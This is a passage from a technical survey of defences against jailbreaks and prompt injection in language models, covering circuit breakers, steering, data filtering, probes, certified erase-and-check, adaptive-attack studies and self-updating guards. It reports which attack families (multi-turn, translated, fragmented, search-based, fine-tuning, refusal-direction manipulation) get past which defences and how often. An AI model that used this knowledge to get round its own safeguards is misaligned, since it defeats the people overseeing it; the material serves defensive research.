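As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, or internal representations. Circuit breaking trains the model so that the representations behind a harmful answer no longer lead to one. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trains small add-on weights in the other copy with two losses:

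L_s = ReLU( cos( rep_orig(x_s), rep_cb(x_s) ) )

L_r = ‖ rep_orig(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r) ‖₂

L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r

Here x_s is harmful text, x_r is text on which behaviour should stay the same, and the two "rep" terms are the representations in the original and modified models. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising L_s turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so L_s has no further effect once the two representations are at right angles. L_r penalises any change in the representation of x_r.

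The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the loss for disrupting harmful text has weight c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and the other loss has weight c_r = αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with only the first loss and ends with both weighted equally.

The choice of training text matters too, because Llama-3 already refuses many harmful requests, and a refusal would not produce the representations that the method needs to change. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many training examples and kept only the harmful answers. They added refusals to the harmless text so that the model would still decline politely.

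In one test, Llama-3 was given a reply that already began like a drug recipe, both with and without the built-in defence. The two models' representations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards while the models were still reading the supplied words. The representations stayed close at layer 5, as expected, because the training had targeted layers 10 and 20. A model in this disrupted state may produce incoherent text instead of a clear refusal.

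On Llama-3, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate over the ten settings from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed the MT-Bench score. But refusals on WildChat, a collection of user conversations used to test for over-refusal, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection also depended on how closely the harms in training resembled those in the test. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime transferred less well than training on broad categories. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later reported a 100% success rate with a modified white-box attack and concluded that the original robustness claims might be too high.

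### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. The developer records activations for safe and unsafe prompts at a chosen layer and derives a direction v from the contrast, for instance by subtracting one average from the other. At run time, the software replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α controls the strength of the push towards refusal. Removing the addition restores the original model. A strong push on every request would probably cause many needless refusals, so Wong and colleagues propose steering only when a prompt appears unsafe, and only in the layers most closely linked to refusal. That makes the defence depend on a detector as well.

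The technique can also be used for more than harmful requests. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies it to the order of priority among instructions, because a model may still give too much internal weight to a low-priority instruction.

Attackers with white-box access can use the same technique in reverse. When Zou and colleagues manipulated the directions linked to refusal in the original Llama-3, it complied with 91.2% of harmful requests. The version with circuit breakers complied with 8.7%.

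### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All of these methods start with a model that may already have learned dangerous facts. Filtering the training data aims to prevent the model from learning them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of the same design from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

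The filter first looked for documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This check took little compute, and more than 90% of documents passed it. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. In the shorter final stage, the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, so a word list on its own discards a lot of harmless science.

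The classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. But to add this defence to an existing model, a developer would have to train the model again from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model never saw the options together, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, filtering worked better as a defence than no filtering but slightly worse than circuit breakers. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but these were small models without chat training, so the tests give little evidence of how filtering would affect a full assistant.

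A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models performed well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breakers reduced this ability. The ability could be an advantage in a hosted service, because the provider could give only trusted researchers access to a restricted database.

Filtering training data works by keeping certain knowledge out of the model, so it is unlikely to help against prompt injection. An injected instruction to forward a file, for example, relies on abilities that a useful assistant needs.

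### Reading the model without changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and leaves them as they are. Logistic regression is the simplest kind. For the activation vector hₜ at token t, it calculates

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hₜ + b)))

The developer runs the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for harmful text and close to 0 for harmless text. The system stops the answer when pₜ passes a threshold. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. For h = (0.2, 0.4), the sum is −1 and p is about 0.27.

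Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers trained on the same data. They set each probe's threshold to give roughly the same over-refusal on WildChat, and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if the probe flagged any token. Across five settings on Llama-3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probes or optimise against them, so these figures may overstate how well the probes work.

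Other methods use gradients instead of activations. GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those from known unsafe prompts. In the 2026 revision of their survey, Hong and colleagues tested GradSafe on open models with 100 harmful requests under a range of attacks. It reduced the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points, a small but statistically detectable gain.

A probe is hard to classify as an input, model or output defence because it needs access to the model's internals but doesn't change them, and its result usually affects the output. Wang and colleagues call checks of this kind "intra-processing" guardrails and note that they typically require white-box access. They also put circuit breakers in this group, although that method changes the weights in advance and needs no check at run time. Hong and colleagues instead classify probes as inner-state detection,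 and circuit breakers and steering as direct changes to the model. For a defender model, it helps to record both the access a defence needs and whether it alters the model.

The two approaches can also work together. Circuit breakers change activations so markedly that a probe could detect when one has triggered, and the system could then show the user a clear refusal instead of garbled text.

The methods differ more in what they require beforehand than in what they cost per request:

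| Method | What the developer needs | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights, computation for fine-tuning, harmful requests with refusals or ranked answers | None |
| Instruction hierarchy | Weights, computation for reinforcement learning, conflict tasks with automatic checks | None, but the software must label each message's role |
| Adversarial training | Weights, computation for training, attack prompts | None |
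| Circuit breakers | Weights, computation for fine-tuning, harmful answers and harmless text | None |
| Activation steering | Access to activations at run time, contrasting prompts | An addition at each chosen layer |
| Data filtering | The training corpus, a word list or classifier, computation for full training | None |
| Probe | Access to activations at run time, labelled texts | A small calculation at each token it checks |

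### After someone downloads the weights

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer with their own software. They can leave out the input and output guards, as well as probes and steering, even if the company publishes these with the model. Only changes to the weights reliably come with the download.

An instruction hierarchy also stays with the model when someone downloads it, but it offers little protection against that person, because they write the system message, which has the highest rank. The hierarchy can still protect their application from its users and from text on the web.

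People can also train a downloaded model further, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within several hundred steps of further training, often far fewer. In their experiments, even training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly made circuit breakers ineffective, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could unintentionally do the same. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

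The filtered models also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as the other safeguards in the study could resist. Adding false information about biological threats to strengthen the filtering brought no convincing benefit. In some cases, the added documents even raised scores on the test, perhaps because they taught the model to guess better. No combination of defences held when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied relevant passages in the prompt.

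*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing one subject, medical text, while the model learned everything else. It interleaved ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of further training as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers. Stronger suppression reduced performance on the material the model was supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved with model size.

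Researchers still dispute the reason for this resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the gap O'Brien and colleagues measured may come from the numerical form of the weights as well as the missing knowledge. Their experiments on these models ran for only a few hundred training steps, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000. But they undermine the assumption that a model must be slow to learn something just because its training data left it out.

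*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard tested so far, but describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. The study used models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on virus-related tasks, especially in larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists data curation, tamper-resistant training and realistic tests of tampering as open problems.

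## How well do defences handle attacks they were not built for?

A defender model records whether a defence is meant for known or unknown attacks. In practice there are degrees of novelty, and they form a rough scale:

- **A prompt seen before:** the same text is in the defence's training data or on its blocklist.
- **A new prompt of a known family:** the wording is new but the technique is familiar, as with one more role-play or one more optimised suffix.
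- **A new family:** the technique itself is missing from the training data.
- **An attack designed against this defence:** the attacker studies or queries the defence and changes the attack until it works. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

The scale isn't perfectly tidy. An adaptive attacker may start from a familiar technique, and may never move far from it.

### Results by attack family

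The attack-by-attack results from Wang and colleagues show the same kind of drop, although they did not sort their nine attacks this way. The table gives the share of attack prompts that got past each of three defences protecting Llama-3. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past a defence.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | SmoothLLM | GuardReasoner on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts collected online | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.9% |
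| LLM-Fuzzer (variations on hand-written templates) | 0.0% | 81.0% | 2.0% |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (automated search for readable prompts) | 42.0% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| TAP (another model drafts and revises) | 94.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| DrAttack (request split into fragments) | 94.0% | 66.0% | 36.0% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 100.0% | 57.5% | 34.9% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 99.5% | 89.3% | 74.0% |
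| X-Teaming (multi-turn, adapts to the target) | 100.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% |

Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier, blocked all 1,000 hand-written prompts. It may have seen some of them in training, because the collection they came from was online in 2023 and Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024. It also blocked all the LLM-Fuzzer prompts, which were new but belonged to a family it evidently recognised. It let through 94% of the prompts from TAP and DrAttack and every request in Bengali. The Bengali requests use no trick apart from the language, so a detector of jailbreak wording has little to find. Wang and colleagues did not examine each guard's training data, so where an attack falls on the scale is partly a guess.

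Prompt Guard stopped all of the LLM-Fuzzer attacks but almost none of the TAP attacks, although both methods adapt to the system they attack. LLM-Fuzzer probably failed because its variations stayed too close to the templates. An evaluation that includes an adaptive attack may therefore still test a defence only on attacks similar to those it already knows.

SmoothLLM, which alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers, let through 2% of prompts from GCG, the attack it was built for, and 91% of those from X-Teaming. On Vicuna, the rates were 27% and 97%. The SmoothLLM column seems to count any final answer that did not look like a refusal, including harmless ones, so these figures are higher than SmoothLLM's attack success rates. The perplexity filter has the narrowest range because it caught only GCG prompts.

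GuardReasoner held up best, but it still missed about a third of the fragmented and Bengali requests and most of the multi-turn prompts. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded at least 95% of the time on Llama-3 when Llama Guard, WildGuard or GuardReasoner checked the model's answers. Only GradientCuff, a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in the protected model's gradients, did better. It limited X-Teaming's success rate to 64% on Llama-3, but only to 93% on Vicuna. An unfamiliar model can weaken a defence that relies on the model's internals as much as an unfamiliar attack can.

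### A guarantee for a fixed set of attacks

Some defences come with a proof instead of a test score. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced one called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe, and a number d chosen in advance. In its simplest version, it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
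2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Then remove the last two tokens, the last three and so on, up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a plainly worded harmful request P. An attacker appends a suffix α of at most d tokens to fool it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, and the filter flags it. It makes no difference which tokens the attacker chose or how much the attacker knows about the defence. Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee as

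E[ erase-and-check(P + α) ] ≥ E[ filter(P) ] for every α with |α| ≤ d

Both functions return 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over a collection of harmful prompts. The detection rate under attack can't fall below the filter's detection rate on the same prompts without an attack, so measuring the guarantee requires no attack prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests held out from the same dataset. The DistilBERT rate would probably be lower on a more varied set of requests.

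The number of checks depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. For a received prompt of n = 40 tokens and d = 20, the counts are:

| What the attacker may add | Growth in the number of checks | Checks for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | d | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | n · d | 611 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens, scattered anywhere | nᵈ | more than 600 billion |

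To protect against up to 20 scattered tokens, the procedure has to try every subset of up to 20 tokens, since any could be the attacker's. But Kumar and colleagues stopped at six scattered tokens with DistilBERT, when checking each prompt took 28 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Protecting against a single block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds.

Each extra check also raises the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. In the suffix version with d = 20, the Llama 2 filter labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Its accuracy fell faster when the procedure removed blocks from anywhere in the prompt, because there were more versions to misjudge. DistilBERT's accuracy stayed above 98% in that setting, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts.

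A variant that needs less compute checks only a random sample of the shortened versions. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The DistilBERT filter on its own caught none of the prompts with 20-token suffixes. But the variant has no guarantee, because it may skip the version with the whole suffix removed. The suffixes were also optimised against the filter and not the random sampling, so this test was not a fully adaptive attack.

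The proof requires the prompt to contain the harmful request word for word, with a limited number of tokens added. If the attacker paraphrases the request, translates it into Bengali or spreads it over several messages, erasing tokens cannot recover the original. A 200-token role-play story is also too long for d = 20. The guarantee also doesn't cover a request that the filter misses in its plain form. Erase-and-check therefore covers prompts nobody has seen, even from an attacker who knows the defence completely, but only within a set of changes that its designers fixed in advance. Most of the attacks in the table by Wang and colleagues fall outside that set.

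### The average case and the worst case

Most published success rates are averages over a list of attacks. A security engineer usually wants to know about the worst case. For a defence D, let S(D, a) be the probability that attack a succeeds. Then

Average case = (1/n) · Σ S(D, aᵢ)

Worst case = max S(D, a), taken over all a in 𝒜

In the first formula, a₁ to aₙ are attacks that somebody listed, often before the defence existed. In the second, 𝒜 contains every attack that the attacker's access and budget allow, and the attacker picks one after seeing how the defence behaves.

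A defence's average attack success rate can be much lower than its worst case. A defence that stored the 100 prompts of a public test set and blocked exactly those would have an average of zero on that set. Its worst case would be the same as with no defence, because changing one word would get a prompt through. Real defences are less extreme, but GuardReasoner had a low average on Llama-3 even though X-Teaming almost always succeeded against it. Wang and colleagues define a jailbreak in worst-case terms, as a search for the prompt most likely to produce a harmful answer, but their leaderboard uses averages.

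Nobody can try every possible text, so researchers can only put bounds on how often a defence fails in the worst case. A search for attacks gives a lower bound, because a better search might find attacks that it missed. To report a success rate for an adaptive attack, researchers usually search separately for each harmful goal and count the goals for which they find an attack that works. A certificate gives an upper bound, but for a smaller set of attacks. For the Llama 2 version of erase-and-check, at most 8% of those 520 requests could get past the defence with a suffix of up to d tokens.

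### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The largest test of this kind comes from a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised safety prompt.
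- **Training:** Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to resist prompt injection.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PIGuard, a newer version of Prompt Guard, and Google's Model Armor flag suspicious text.
- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel tests whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

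The team used automated search, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning and, for one defence, a gradient method. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence they chose the attack they expected to work best.

Seven of the defences can be compared on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent with tools reads text that contains an injection. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template. The search could query the system up to 800 times for each of 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. Both models date from 2025.

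| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
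| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack template every time, but the search succeeded against it in three-quarters of cases. A new defence tested on that model with that template would therefore have scored perfectly even if it did nothing.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained against prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which had held attacks on Llama-3 to an average success rate of 3.8% in its own 2024 tests. The same attacker got past StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tried.

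PIGuard looks like the strongest of the detectors, but with it in place, Gemini's score for doing the user's tasks fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's resistance would hold if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. They also conclude that the prompting defences protected the model no better than having no defence. That conclusion fits the Gemini results, but it fits less well with GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance with 80 cases. More search might close the gap, and the team expects that repeated runs would reach a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

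They deliberately left out "plan-then-execute" defences, in which the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't add a tool call to the plan. This design would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen scenarios. As with erase-and-check, the protection comes from a restriction, but here it falls on the user, who can't give the agent tasks where its next step depends on what an email says.

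### Do ordinary attackers have this much knowledge and time?

A developer could object that hardly any attackers have a full description of a chatbot's defences, a search program and unlimited time. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this objection. They set out to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes, and they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. An operator with limited money may care a good deal about how much effort an attack takes.

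Information about the defence helped the search but wasn't essential. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any and in 95% with a full description. Against the detectors, however, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service need not reveal. Nasr and colleagues give no automated results without the score, so their figures for detectors may overstate how often an outsider would succeed. Competition participants weren't told that a defence might be present, and they still produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors.

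The search also needed fewer queries than its limit allowed. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Those medians leave out failed searches, so they somewhat understate the number of queries the attack needed. Still, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which a script can send in an afternoon. The reinforcement-learning attacks took more effort because they involved training a model.

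The competition gives the best support for the developer's reply, because most submissions failed. With a defence in place, no more than 1.3% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in any reported challenge. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate ranged from 0.3% with MELON to 43.7% with Spotlighting. The rates are low partly because some participants were beginners or submitted in bulk, and because a submission counted only if the agent also finished the user's task. The rates also can't be used to rank defences. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it (28.8%), which more likely reflects who attacked which version, and when, than any harm done by the defence.

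A low attack success rate per attempt protects against someone who tries once or twice. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.2% per attempt, that chance would be 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures. So the defence is more useful to an operator who can suspend an account after a handful of suspicious messages than to one who can't tell a returning attacker from a new customer.

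Participants' skill also varied widely. Together they beat all 29 scenarios in which they could be compared with the automated search, while the search beat 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. One of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that few individuals can match a good search program, but that a large enough group will include someone who can.

Others can sometimes copy what that person finds. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) studied 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak transferred more readily when it worked strongly on the first model and when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. An attacker could therefore prepare on a downloaded model and send very few queries to the real target. Copying doesn't always work, though, and the standard template scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini.

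OpenAI has since tried a more restricted attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to attack other models under rules meant to be realistic. The attacker could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and had a limited number of queries. It found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. This addresses the complaint about access but not the one about resources, because training the attacker took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker also often saw token probabilities, which most outsiders would not.

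This evidence supports the developer's reply for casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The reply is much weaker for an agent that handles money or private files, because a single success in several hundred attempts can cause the damage.

### Preparing for attacks that don't exist yet

Training on more examples of old attacks has a poor record of preparing models for new ones. Nasr and colleagues compare it with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images failed as soon as attackers adapted. Searching for new attacks throughout training did work, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Wallace and colleagues argue that language models have the same problem, quickly overfitting to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and remaining open to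 attackers who adapt. They trained GPT-5.6 against their learning attacker and report high robustness across many tests, but still call the problem "far from solved".

Other researchers look for what old and new attacks have in common. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones. Its method extracts those techniques from published attacks and trains a model on many combinations of them. If the hypothesis is right, a developer gains more from covering more techniques than from collecting more prompts, although the training would still not cover a new technique.

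*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes an activation-steering defence trained without any jailbreak prompts or strategies. Existing steering defences use a fixed set of jailbreaks to learn which direction pushes the model towards refusal, and they can fail on unfamiliar attacks. The new method searches the model's internal representations for directions that imitate the effect of a jailbreak, then trains the defence against these simulated states. It relies on the assumption that jailbreaks with very different wording disturb the model in similar ways.

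The transfer results give that assumption some support. If shared representations explain why one jailbreak works on many models, a defence aimed at those representations might stop many jailbreaks. But an attacker who knows about such a defence can look for a disturbance that the simulation missed. Circuit Breakers also work by changing representations, and they failed against the trained attacker.

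Claims that a defence handles new kinds of attack need a stricter test than the usual split between training and test data. If a developer trains on half of a collection of role-play prompts and tests on the other half, the result covers only new prompts from a known family. To test a new family, the developer has to keep every prompt that uses a given technique out of the training data, including disguised variants from other collections. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a commercial model with a public benchmark, because they don't know what was in the model's training data. In an adaptive test, the attacker avoids this problem by writing new prompts after the defence is finished, but the result depends on how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask developers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, and to release them in a form that other people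 can easily attack.

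## What does a defence gain by learning from attacks after release?

When a jailbreak works against a hosted model, its text is usually in the operator's logs. The operator can use it to change the defence so that the same technique fails next time. How much this helps depends on how soon someone notices the attack and how well the changed defence works on prompts it hasn't seen.

### What changes, and how fast

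A dynamic defence, unlike a static one, changes between releases in response to attacks observed in use. The part that changes can be anything from a list of blocked phrases to the protected model itself. The speeds in this table are approximate.

| What changes | Who or what changes it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A list of rules or blocked patterns | An engineer, or a language model that writes patterns | Minutes to hours |
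| A store of past attacks, which the guard searches for similar prompts | Software that adds entries | Seconds for one entry, weeks for a scheduled refresh |
| The instructions given to a guard model | An engineer or an optimisation program | Hours |
| The guard's weights | A training program, often with people confirming the attacks | Seconds for a tiny adjustment, about a day for full retraining |
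| The protected model's weights | The model's developer | Often weeks, because the whole model needs new tests |

Researchers use the word "dynamic" in two ways. In the taxonomy by Wang and colleagues, a defence is dynamic if it alters the input and static if it only analyses it. Yet their introduction explains "dynamic" as "adaptive", which suggests learning. Hong and colleagues use the word for online learning, and the definition above follows them. The same defence can therefore be dynamic in one sense and static in the other. SmoothLLM is dynamic for Wang and colleagues because it changes characters in the prompt, although its procedure stays the same while it runs. A classifier that only reads prompts would be static in their scheme even if its operator retrained it every night.

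Online learning in the strict sense means updating after each new example. Most dynamic guards collect a batch of examples first.

### Rapid Response: from one example to a new guard

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, note that people had publicly broken even strong static defences, such as circuit breakers, within hours of release. They proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and blocking the whole class soon afterwards. Their procedure has four steps:

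1. **Observe.** The operator finds a few jailbreaks that worked. The experiments assume that this happens after the user has received the answer, for instance because the check is too slow to run live.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarises the strategy behind each jailbreak, then writes prompts in the same style for other harmful goals. The team made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. **Update the guard.** A training program fine-tunes an input classifier on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and a set of harmless requests.
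4. **Reset the threshold.** The team adjusts the score at which the guard blocks a prompt, aiming to keep the refusal rate where it was.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies on three models that are now dated, including GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 2 checking the inputs. They also tested a variant of each strategy, such as Morse code where the observed prompts used a Caesar cipher. After one example of each strategy, the retrained guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the observed kind and by 93.6% on the unseen variants.

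They compared fine-tuning with four updates that need fewer resources. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to block. With a single example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of the observed kind of attack more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard did. Text patterns match wording, so rewording an attack easily gets it past them.

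Much of the result comes from the generated variants. When the team fine-tuned the guard on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. With the full set of variants, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned guard, though less consistently.

The "unseen" test attacks all used one of six strategies that the guard had already encountered, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the guard handles new strategies. The attackers also didn't adapt their attacks to the updated guard. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the training and the test both drew those requests from the WildChat collection, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the guard partly overfitted to it.

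*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted the framework in the safeguards it described in May 2025, and that OpenAI has proposed something similar.

### Learning new attacks without losing old protection

Rapid Response leaves open how the operator finds the first example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, let the guard pick out unfamiliar prompts itself. They built a small classifier of 137 million parameters with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer assistant. The classifier turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

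d_c(x) = √( (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) )

Here μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a gap count for more in directions where training prompts differ little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains the guard on it. The best threshold was the distance that only 1% of the training prompts exceeded.

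Each update used one prompt and adjusted a small set of add-on weights. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates. Requests in Base64 or Zulu took more updates, and the slowest attack to learn took 38.

A model that trains on new data can lose what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on ordinary English prompts stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value and ended at about 85%. When Yang and colleagues retrained all the weights, F1 ended at 80%. They also trained one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, and it blocked every test prompt. But they tested the guard on each attack after training it on that attack, so the results don't show whether it still blocked the first attack after learning the tenth.

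A more serious gap in the experiment is that every prompt used for an update was a real jailbreak labelled "unsafe". Live traffic also contains odd but harmless prompts, such as a driver's question in Zulu about a toll invoice. A guard that had learned to block everything in Zulu would have scored perfectly on the Zulu test, because that test contained only attacks. The test for forgetting would also have missed the mistake, because its harmless prompts were in ordinary English.

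Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a commercial guard that faced such traffic. Since April 2026, their system, SESG, has been the main way that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates its guard. Once staff confirm that the guard has missed a threat, several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. The harmless half includes near misses, which for a gambling threat are requests about the same games that ask for help with quitting or staying safe.

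SESG then runs the deployed guard on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guard got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 0.8 or less, and adds a sample of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard from the original base model on everything kept in this and all earlier rounds. SESG releases the new guard if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If the guard scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG gets new examples. If it scores between 90 and 95, it gets a further stage of reinforcement learning.

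One might expect each update to make the guard more suspicious. In the two rounds for which Ming and colleagues give error rates, the opposite happened:

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, original guard | Harmful requests caught, updated guard | Harmless requests flagged, original guard | Harmless requests flagged, updated guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
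| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original guard already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but only because it blocked most role-play, so almost all the benefit of that update was fewer false alarms. The gambling update did worse without the easy examples, flagging 8.8% of harmless requests and catching fewer harmful ones.

The guard also kept its earlier protection. After six rounds, it scored higher than the original guard on five of six general safety benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. Its scores fell in some rounds. The gambling round lowered its score on one benchmark by 4 points, but it regained most of that loss in later rounds.

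Ming and colleagues drew their main tests from Sangfor's own traffic and selected six threats out of fifteen, so the scores may overstate how well the system works. They also recreated three published attacks that the guard had not trained on, and its F1 on these was between 92 and 97. SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that came up in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. SESG also handles only single-turn exchanges, so it cannot yet learn from the multi-turn attacks that got past most of the guards Wang and colleagues tested.

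### Attacks that nobody notices

A dynamic defence learns nothing from an attack it doesn't detect. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their new threats, two of them never triggered an update. Both were misinformation, one about territorial claims and the other about physical dangers. The requests read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard did not flag them as unfamiliar. Its F1 score on the territorial misinformation was 18.8 out of 100.

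SESG looks for new subjects as well as strange wording. It scores each conversation by its average distance in meaning from the ten nearest training examples, groups the distant ones, and sends a group to staff once it contains 30 conversations. Even so, Sangfor hears about new kinds of harm mostly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

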